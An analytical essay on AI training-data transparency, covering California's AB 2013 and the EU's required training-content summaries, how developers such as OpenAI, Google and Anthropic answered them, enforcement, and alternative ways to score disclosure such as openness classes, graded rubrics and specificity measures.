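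Open data can also help explain puzzling results. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, rewarding its answers at random. This should have taught the model nothing about mathematics, yet its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions, and the extra training made it more likely to repeat what it had memorized. Outsiders can't check this because they can't search Alibaba's training data.

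Ai2 later ran a similar experiment with Olmo 3, after filtering its training data to remove text that overlapped with the tests. Random rewards brought no improvement. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that memorization caused Qwen's gain. With Olmo 3, though, other researchers can inspect the training data, look for overlap that Ai2 missed and repeat the experiment.

The 2025 Index doesn't score Ai2 because Wan and colleagues left out non-profit and academic developers, whose practices differ from those of companies. That is reasonable for an index meant to influence companies, and it avoids a problem in the first edition, where BLOOMZ lost points on questions about commercial services. But a researcher who used the ranking to choose a model to study would not find Ai2's OLMo on it, and even IBM's model, which scored 95 points, comes without an overlap figure.

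## What regulators and rights holders learn from required training-data summaries

Companies can decline to take part in the Index, as several did in 2025, but the law requires them to publish a training-data summary if they offer a generative AI system to Californians or a general-purpose AI model (the EU's term for a foundation model) in the EU. Newspapers, authors and regulators who want to know what data a developer used will usually start with these summaries.

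### What California requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Its text, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to post online documentation about their training data, including "a high-level summary of the datasets". According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the stated aim was to let consumers compare competing systems and decide how much to trust them.

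*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Klyman and Bommasani of the Index team, traces how legislators narrowed California's AB 2013. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. Opponents objected that the bill was technically impractical, used vague terms and did too little to protect trade secrets, and committee amendments reduced the requirement to "a high-level summary". The Senate then allowed developers to give the amount of data in general ranges, added exemptions for uses such as operating aircraft, and limited the law to generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law never defines "high-level".

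California law requires the summary to cover twelve items. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses them in fewer than 300 words for all of the company's systems combined.

| Required item | OpenAI's answer | Would it fit most large developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | Public data, partners, users, human trainers; no names | Yes |
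| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps the systems understand language and the world | Yes |
| Amount of data | "trillions of tokens" | Yes |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Mostly |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain | Yes |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | No direct answer, apart from the mention of partners | Yes |
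| Personal information | Some data "may include" it | Yes |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it | Yes |
| Cleaning and processing | "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | Yes |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing | No |
| Date of first use | 2021 | No |
| Synthetic data | Used | Yes |

Only the two dates are specific to OpenAI, and the second is puzzling because the company released GPT-3 in 2020. That date may refer only to systems that the law covers. OpenAI also tells users that they can opt out of training through its Privacy Portal, which is useful to them but doesn't help an author whose book OpenAI obtained elsewhere.

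Google published one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. Shen and colleagues quote its answers on copyright and personal data. Google is more direct than OpenAI about personal information, stating that some datasets include it. On copyright, it says datasets "may include or reference" protected material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". That wording covers both data Google paid for and data it believes it can use without paying. Readers also can't tell which products used which data.

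Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three. It addresses all the items and gives some information about how the company acquires and processes data. But Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train their models. modelrepublic reports in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that a detection tool classified Anthropic's document as written by AI, and that the document's title still contained "[DRAFT]". Neither finding shows that the content is wrong, though the leftover "[DRAFT]" suggests that nobody checked the document very carefully.

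Smaller companies may imitate these answers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers had been waiting for the big companies to publish first and would probably base their own statements on them. The Index's sample answers had a similar effect, but they included places for names and figures. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), published before the law took effect, responds to the item about purpose by saying the data furthers the company's mission to "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)".

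### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued in federal court to block AB 2013. It argued that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, in violation of the First. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an encyclopedia article, describes a further argument that the law is unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't define "high-level", "datasets" or "data point". California's Department of Justice said it would defend the law.

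The arguments about secrecy and vagueness are hard to combine. If a statement like OpenAI's satisfies the law, xAI could comply without telling its competitors anything useful. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI similarly said that compliance by OpenAI and Anthropic weakens xAI's trade-secret claim. If the law requires much more, xAI has more to lose, but OpenAI and Google have probably not complied. The undefined term "high-level" was added to the bill as a concession to its opponents.

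xAI's complaint about the law's purpose is more persuasive. It argued that AB 2013 doesn't make clear how consumers would benefit from the information, so the real beneficiaries would be competitors. Shen and colleagues, who support transparency, also think that the law's disclosures don't match its goals.

### The EU's form

The EU gives developers a form to fill in. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". It has fields for:

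- the model's name and release date, the types of data, and a size range for each type
- large public datasets, licensed data and other private datasets
- the names of web crawlers, when they collected data, and the most relevant domains they visited
- user data, and synthetic data with the models that produced it
- how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary must cover every stage of training, but developers need to list private datasets only if their existence is already public. The form has no question about who licensed data to the developer, but the Index has one, at least for the five largest licensed sources.

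Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* explains that the group proposed precise figures for dataset size and composition, but the Commission chose broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. The top range has no upper limit, so it would include both the 12 trillion tokens IBM used for Granite and the 40 trillion Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. A forecaster using the token method could get only a minimum from the top range.

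Still, OpenAI disclosed much more on this form than in its California statement. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, subject to users' settings. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, and says it collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release. It also gives a start date of about March 2013 for its web crawling, which is before OpenAI existed and five years earlier than the date in its California statement. The date might refer to older web archives, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

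Some answers in the summaries are evasive. One question on the form is whether the developer has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No", though none of the other yes-or-no questions in its summary has that option. It then described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. A publisher can't tell whether OpenAI paid anyone specifically for training data.

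The domain-name field should be the most useful one for website owners. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of a requirement to list the "top 10 percent". OpenAI named no domains, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no company had named the particular websites it crawled. Most companies that used Common Crawl didn't say which version, so a publisher couldn't look up which of its pages that version contained. Mistral left out its crawler's name, which a site owner needs in order to block it.

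### Grades for the EU summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries separately for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). By early December 2026, the lab had listed 80 summaries in its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and graded 64 of them. The table shows some of the results.

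| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries received B+ or better for usefulness, and the most common grade was D+. None of those 11 came from the best-known chatbot developers. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative build open models and have less reason to withhold information, but their grades show that a developer can give useful answers on this form.

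A summary's transparency and usefulness grades sometimes differ. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 received an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, while Adobe's Firefly received a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness. Among the 24 summaries with a C+ for transparency, usefulness ranged from B+ to D. The grades are the judgments of one research group that wants stronger disclosure, but they are direct evidence that summaries with the same transparency grade can differ considerably in how useful they are to readers.

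IBM and Writer, which had the two highest scores on the 2025 Index, don't appear in the graded list. The lab found no summaries for four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's Palmyra models, though it believes all six require one. This finding is preliminary, and the lab says that summaries are often hard to find. xAI has published EU summaries for at least two models, despite its lawsuit in California.

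A company that hasn't published a summary may still have disclosed information elsewhere. Rights holders could learn more about an older Granite model from IBM's report to the Index than they could about most of the models with EU summaries. A company can evidently score well on the Index without filing a legally required summary, and the summaries that are filed may not be useful.

### How much disclosure each purpose needs

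Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into levels and work out the least that would serve various purposes. The table gives some of their examples.

| Level | What the developer provides | What it could help someone do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size, processing, and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Choose a product that doesn't use personal data |
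| 1b. Supply-chain information | How the developer collected the data, plus consent, licences, suppliers and workers | Assess compliance with licensing law, or look for forced labour |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer on whether a particular document was in the data | Find out whether a developer used a particular book, or a test question |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Judge whether the data represents a population, if the sample is large and random |
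| 2c. Full access | All the data for at least one part of training, validation or testing | Inspect that data directly |

The two laws mostly require information at levels 1a and 1b. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between a law's aims and the disclosures that would achieve them. For example, AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their data includes copyrighted material, but a copyright holder needs to know whether it includes a particular work. Shen and colleagues similarly criticize the Index for not specifying what each of its many data indicators should help readers achieve.

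Outsiders may be unable to verify even the right level of disclosure. A consumer can read that a developer excluded personal data but can't test the statement thoroughly. These levels also don't cover every question. A developer can reduce bias by giving some examples more weight during training, so a description of the dataset may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues more generally that these laws leave the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems hidden.

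### An author looking for one book

Suppose an author thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI trained a model on their book. They read in OpenAI's California statement that its data "may be protected by copyright". Bayes' rule shows how much this should change their estimate:

odds after reading = odds before × P(statement if the book was used) / P(statement if it was not)

OpenAI could publish the same sentence in either case, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Reading the statement therefore leaves the author's odds at 60 to 40.

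Suppose OpenAI offered a tool for checking whether a book was in its training data, with hypothetical error rates: it correctly identifies 95% of the books OpenAI used and wrongly identifies 5% of those it didn't. A positive result would help this author far more than the whole California statement. It would multiply the odds that the book was used by 0.95/0.05 = 19, raising them from 1.5 to 28.5, or a probability of about 97%.

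An author who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on their book can find a few clues in the model's EU summary, which lists document-sharing services among the types of site OpenAI crawled. The author could also search Common Crawl for passages from the book, but OpenAI doesn't say which versions it used or which pages it filtered out. A match would make it more likely that the book was in the training data, but wouldn't prove it.

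Testing a model won't settle whether a book was in its training data either. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorize a passage without ever reproducing it when asked. Other research they cite found that a model can produce a passage word for word even though the passage was not in its training data. Membership access, which would let people check whether a work is in the training data, is also difficult because developers would have to decide whether a translation, a paraphrase or a few quoted paragraphs counts as the book.

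A lawsuit can give authors better access to training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US court let authors inspect training data for unauthorized use of their work. But people without evidence may struggle to get that far. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court but doesn't bind it, treats the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It treats the questions about Gemini's answers as relevant, because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to produce them.

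In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) describes the EU's required training-data summary as rights holders' only routine source of information about whether developers respected their opt-outs. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents, mostly from the EU and the US, and found none that created a general duty to tell authors that a developer had trained on their work.

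### Why developers write "may"

A developer that names its sources can give rights holders evidence for a lawsuit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. After that ruling, a developer takes little risk by saying it used books but much more by naming a pirate library as the source.

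The penalty for a vague answer in California is small compared with copyright damages. Shen and colleagues put it at up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. US copyright law allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work in most cases, so a successful claim over 10,000 books could cost $7.5 million, or 3,000 times as much. The difference would be smaller if a court counted one poor statement as many violations. Private parties have little reason to sue over the statement itself, because they must show that the failure to disclose cost them money and they can't collect the penalty.

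Vague wording also protects a developer from making a false statement. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that its data contains no personal information, but nobody can disprove the claim that the data "may include" some. Even a plain "yes" to whether the data includes copyrighted material would tell readers little, since an author's work is protected as soon as it is created and almost any large collection of web pages will contain protected material.

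Trade secrets and confidentiality clauses are part of the reason summaries omit details, but developers have also resisted disclosures that would help individual rights holders. Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reports that an OpenAI representative urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let copyright owners sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual damages if higher, when a developer failed to provide the required list or notice.

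### Enforcement

Shen and colleagues also identify a gap between what a law requires and what authorities can check. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, although California's attorney general can sue. The researchers compare this gap to the one in US food labeling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet federal agencies stopped random checks.

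The EU has stronger penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher amount is the limit, so the 3% figure applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Article 101 of the AI Act sets these fines for general-purpose models. Shen and colleagues cite Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act.

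The prospect of fines seems to have persuaded companies to publish summaries. The duty to publish began in August 2025 for new models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral at first gave only brief descriptions in other documents. Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's count reached 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before fines became possible. Some of the increase reflects new models and more thorough searching. Most of the summaries still received low grades for usefulness, so the threat of fines has so far increased their number more than it has improved their quality.

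Developers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish summaries for them, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The law firm also says that the Commission won't audit the content of datasets but can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. However, the summaries rarely give rights holders the evidence to support a complaint. Developers' employees have better information, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has launched tools for both complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

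### What regulators can learn privately

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published the required training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. The Office separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to reply.

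TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission made these requests under Article 91 and didn't publicly name the recipients. The Commission can also evaluate models under Article 92. Developers of these models must generally document the technical information listed in Annex XI of the Act, including training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. The public form has no field for any of these. Regulators may therefore be able to obtain a figure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld from the Index, though forecasters may never see it.

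The public summary is a poor guide to what regulators know, and what they learn privately doesn't help an author unless it leads to a correction or a public decision. The AI Office was still investigating the summaries in early December, according to the AI Accountability Lab. A case could take years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

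### Who can use a summary

Even an accurate, detailed summary may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Most consumers won't read a long account of data sources. Those who do may have no better alternative, since developers train most large language models on as much of the internet as they can collect. Companies can also respond by relabelling their data instead of changing how they obtain it, a risk similar to the one with sesame labels.

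The best reply to this criticism is that consumers don't have to be the main readers. Journalists, researchers and lawyers can compare summaries and explain them to others, and Shen and colleagues themselves recommend supporting such intermediaries. Maynard, who built a dataset of the EU summaries, thinks that readers can learn little from a single summary, by design, and that any value comes from comparing them. The EU's standard form makes comparison much easier than California's free text does, because a reader can check the same field in every summary and see who avoided the question.

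Some evidence suggests that this scrutiny reaches regulators. The AI Accountability Lab published its assessment on 7 August and shared its findings with the AI Office. Euractiv reported the results, and the Commission sent its formal requests less than three weeks later. The Commission had already been in contact with developers, so the timing doesn't show that the assessment caused the requests.

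Specific answers also give litigants leads. A lawyer could ask OpenAI what it collected in 2013, which data came through its "broad partnerships", or which document-sharing sites it crawled. A court or regulator that can demand an answer could make good use of those details. But the details don't settle the original question for an author who has no lawsuit and no reply from the developer.

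## Other ways to score disclosure

A different scoring rule could give developers more reason to publish the details that forecasters, researchers and authors lack. Scorers could check which files a developer has released, grade its answers on a scale, give a separate score for each reader's question, or measure the wording of its documents. They could also test what readers learn from those documents, which no published AI index appears to do yet.

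### Checking what a developer has released

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts models into three classes according to which of 17 components, including code, data and documents, their developers release. A model qualifies for a class only if its developer has released every component the class requires. Nearly all of these must carry an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the material. Training datasets are an exception and can have any licence, or none.

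| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card |
| II. Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus evaluation data and the code for training, testing and running the model |
| I. Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that processed them, and weights saved during training |

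Boilerplate can't replace weights or code, but it could meet some of the other requirements. Class III requires a data card, which summarizes the training data, and a technical report that need not be detailed enough to reproduce the model. A developer with open weights could write both in general terms and probably still qualify. Readers could then test the model but would know little about how the developer trained it. Only Class I lets them inspect the training data.

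According to *The Model Openness Framework*, classes are more meaningful than a calculated index because they specify which essential components developers should provide. They also stop a developer from making up for missing data with a long list of policies. But under the all-or-nothing rule, a developer that has published its training code under a licence that forbids commercial use can remove that code and qualify for a lower class, as long as everything left has an open licence. Read strictly, the rule rewards the developer for withdrawing something researchers could have used.

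The framework is also of little use for comparing closed models. Eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index were scored on models with secret weights, and none of those models would qualify for any class. Writer would get the same result as OpenAI, even though Writer got full marks for compute and OpenAI got zero. A model can also be downloadable and still not count as open, like Llama 2, whose licence restricts how people use it.

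The European Open Source AI Index is less strict. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched it as the successor to Opening Up ChatGPT, a 2023 comparison that soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 developers. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the earlier project used 13 criteria and rated items such as source code, training data and weights as closed, partially open or open. A developer that releases some of its data can be rated partially open, but that rating can cover anything from a small sample to nearly all of the data.

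Much of the European Open Source AI Index's work is checking companies' claims to be open against what they have released. On its news page, the index calls Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, "the least open 'open' AI assistant". It also concluded that Mistral 3, a family of models released in December 2025, was useful to Europe but set no new standard for openness. In these cases the companies used the word "open" as a kind of boilerplate, and the index gave them no credit for it.

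A developer could still game either scheme by releasing files of little use, such as code that doesn't run. Someone has to open the files to catch this. Meta's link to its Llama code, for example, turned out to contain no training code. Data is harder to check than code. Shen and colleagues explain that an outsider can test whether a developer trained on the data it released by comparing the probability the model assigns to that data with the probability it assigns to similar text from elsewhere. Establishing that the release is complete is much harder because outsiders don't know what to look for, so a developer could publish the uncontroversial part of its data and not mention the rest.

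*Europe and Open Source AI Beyond Licenses* (2026) recommends that the EU make the Open Source Initiative's definition a minimum condition for funding and use the Model Openness Framework to reward developers that go further. Funding would give companies a better reason to release training code and data than a place in a ranking does, but it would also increase the temptation to release only the minimum that qualifies.

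### Grading answers on a scale

The best-developed grading schemes for AI companies cover safety documents, not training disclosures. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to grade companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that help graders apply them.

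One criterion is transparency. Graders consider whether the commitments are clear and comprehensive and whether the company gives its reasons. A comprehensive description should allow another organization to put the policy into practice from the description alone. A boilerplate policy would get an E or an F.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade policies. The first is a survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts grade the policies, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. The third is an audit by people with access to confidential information. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may find neighbouring grades hard to tell apart and that many criteria are hard to measure objectively. Their paper illustrates the grades with invented policies, so it doesn't show how well real graders would agree.

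*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores policies from twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Each criterion gets a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Google DeepMind scored 20%, partly because its policy uses phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta's more explicit commitments brought it to 21%. AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's higher score may therefore reflect the wording of its policy more than how carefully it manages risk.

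This scale gives a company 10% on a criterion for barely acknowledging it, so a policy that mentioned all 65 criteria and explained none would score about 10% overall. That is more than Cohere scored and the same as the South Korean company Naver. Scores fall in such a narrow range that 10% is more than half the median. Giving a strict zero to anything below a stated minimum would prevent such a policy from earning credit.

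A company that copied the best practice in these safety policies would score 54%, whereas a developer could have scored 82 on the Index in 2023 by copying its competitors. The score is lower because Stelling and colleagues took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power instead of from what AI companies already do.

The main way for a company to game the grades is to make firmer promises than it intends to keep. Stelling and colleagues say that their method measures whether a commitment is present, not its quality. They cite xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. California's SB 53 may discourage empty promises by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to write "may", while the rubric rewards firmer wording.

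Finer scales also leave more to the scorer's judgment. If the 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such decisions could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it was generous to G42.

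### A minimum before any credit

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) deals with vague answers more effectively. It is a standard for reporting safety tests of whether a model knows things that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. Each criterion lists the minimum information for partial credit and the further details for full credit. A report that leaves out any of the minimum normally gets nothing for that criterion, even if it includes some of the further details.

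*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. The unmet criteria included giving a sample test question and specifying what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

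Coverage also varied within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three companies published these reports before the standard existed, so they can't have written them to suit it, which makes the results a useful baseline. If later reports meet more criteria, researchers can compare them with these earlier ones to see whether the new text contains facts or copied phrases.

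One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, shows why such details matter. It gives a model problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported results from a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. The test's designers recommend a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the newer model was no better.

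McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard grades how a developer reports a test, not the test itself, so a developer could report a poor test perfectly. They also supply model answers and a template, which companies could copy, as Writer and IBM copied the Index's samples. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organization and include that organization's statement in the report.

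Several of these ideas would also apply to training disclosures. The example below shows how an index could score disclosure of training compute on the same three levels, using invented standards and real answers from Meta and IBM.

| Score | What the answer must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than the minimum | "We used large clusters of modern chips" |
| 0.5 | The type of chip, the GPU-hours and the training stages they cover | Meta on Llama 4 |
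| 1 | All of that, plus a total in FLOP and how the developer calculated it | IBM on Granite 3.0 8B |

On a scale with partial credit, Meta would earn half a point for figures that forecasters can use, instead of the zero it got on the Index. Boilerplate would still earn nothing. The company Writer would probably earn a full point even though its compute figure isn't consistent with its GPU-hours, because the scale would measure how much an answer contains, not whether it is right.

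Statements from independent auditors could also help. A developer that considers its compute figure a trade secret could show it to an auditor, who would confirm that it falls within a published range. Forecasters would learn less from this than from the figure itself, but much more than from a refusal to disclose it.

The preference for firm wording carries over less well, because an author learns almost nothing from even a plain statement that the data includes copyrighted material.

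Some graded scales already cover training. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives no credit for little or no disclosure about data, one point for partial details of the sources, and more for the full mix. It scores pre-training and post-training data separately and averages the two. A closed model can earn two of the three points for access if developers can use it through an API, so the index can distinguish between closed models. When a company updates a model, only disclosures explicitly about the new version count, although the company can state which parts haven't changed. Under that rule, IBM could have used figures for Granite 3.0 to describe Granite 3.3 only if it said they still applied.

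Artificial Analysis (2025) says it doesn't assume any particular score is ideal, because safety, competition or the law may justify withholding some information. This is sensible, but companies may still treat a higher score as better.

More scoring levels don't guarantee a more informative total. On *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42, but eight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tied at 31. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI Initiative designed with the EU AI Act in mind, scored highest. Designing for the Act seems to have produced real disclosure here, since the initiative's EU training-data summaries also received top grades for usefulness.

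### One score for each question

An index could list questions that readers need to answer and score each developer on whether its documents answer them, instead of calculating a total. Shen and colleagues have already done much of the work needed for this by matching levels of disclosure to purposes.

The table below illustrates the idea with three questions and three companies, using their disclosures to the 2025 Index. The judgments are rough, and a real index would need written standards for each.

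| Question | IBM | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a forecaster estimate training compute within a factor of three? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a researcher check whether test questions were in the training data? | Partly | No | No |
| Can an author check whether the developer used a particular book? | Partly | No | No |
| Total score on the 2025 Index | 95 | 31 | 35 |

IBM gets "partly" because outsiders can search the public datasets it named but not the data it kept private. OpenAI has a higher total than Meta but answers none of the three questions. A table designed for a business customer would present OpenAI more favorably.

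The 2023 critics wanted something similar. They described transparency as a means to goals such as accountability and objected to adding it up without considering its purpose. In their critique, published by EleutherAI, they wrote that GPT-4 deserved a zero from researchers and a slightly higher score from regulators. But they doubted that any tracking score was worth having and preferred to work on specific tools and policies.

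A survey also suggests that current disclosures suit some people better than others. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users said current practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. Because the policy group was small, its figure could easily be off by 13 points, so the survey doesn't show a real difference between policymakers and builders. The gap between users and the other two groups is harder to dismiss, although the respondents were not a random sample.

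The survey measured how satisfied people were rather than what they had learned. It also complicates the case for sorting scores by type of reader, because all three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, and their priorities changed with the situation. Smith and colleagues conclude that a single standard for everyone won't work. But a policymaker checking a medical answer may want the same thing as any other user, so it would be better to sort scores by question than by profession.

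Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, who run an openness index, found that many people wanted a recommendation for use in schools, a comparison of two models, or a list of models with both source code and scientific documentation, rather than an enormous table of models and features. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, would show different readers different views of the same information. It would also monitor public reporting continuously, so people might learn of a withdrawn disclosure within days instead of at the next annual edition.

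How well this approach resists boilerplate depends on the questions. A general sentence could pass as an answer to "Does the developer explain where its data came from?" but not to "Which five sources supplied the most data?" Companies would lobby for questions they could answer easily, and each would advertise its best result. An index's publisher could limit this by choosing the questions with readers before looking at any answers, and by publishing all the results together.

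### Measuring the wording

Financial researchers have found ways to measure automatically how vague corporate documents are. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) studied the sections of US annual reports in which companies describe their risks. They used software to count specific items, such as names, places, dates and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the text. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, which suggests that investors learned something from them.

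Bingler and colleagues applied a related method to climate reporting. They trained a language model to identify climate commitments and classify them as specific or vague, then used the share of vague ones as a measure of "cheap talk". Companies with more cheap talk tended to have faster-growing emissions. Both projects compared the wording with something outside the document, which nobody seems to have done for AI transparency scores.

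Applied to training disclosures, a simple version of the measure would be:

specificity = number of names, dates and figures / number of words

Here are three invented sentences, counting each name, date or figure once.

| Sentence | Specific items | Words | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| We trained the model on publicly available data. | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| We trained the model on 12 trillion tokens from FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and StarCoderdata. | 4 | 13 | 31% |
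| In 2025, at our offices in Paris, London and Tokyo, we trained the model on publicly available data. | 4 | 18 | 22% |

The measure correctly gives boilerplate a zero. But the third sentence scores nearly as high as the second, although readers learn nothing about the data from the cities. A developer that knew the formula could raise its score by filling its report with offices and dates. Writer's answer about outside testing would also score well because it names the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, even though the surrounding terms came from the Index's sample.

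The formula can also undervalue a good answer. "We do not train on customer data" contains no names or figures, but it matters to customers if it is true. The formula also gives a false number the same score as a correct one.

The closest work on AI documents uses language models as graders instead of counting words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a system that searches the web for a model's documentation. Three language models then label the information on each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. "Mentioned" means the text is superficial or vague, so the label is meant to detect boilerplate directly. Grading 50 models cost less than $3.

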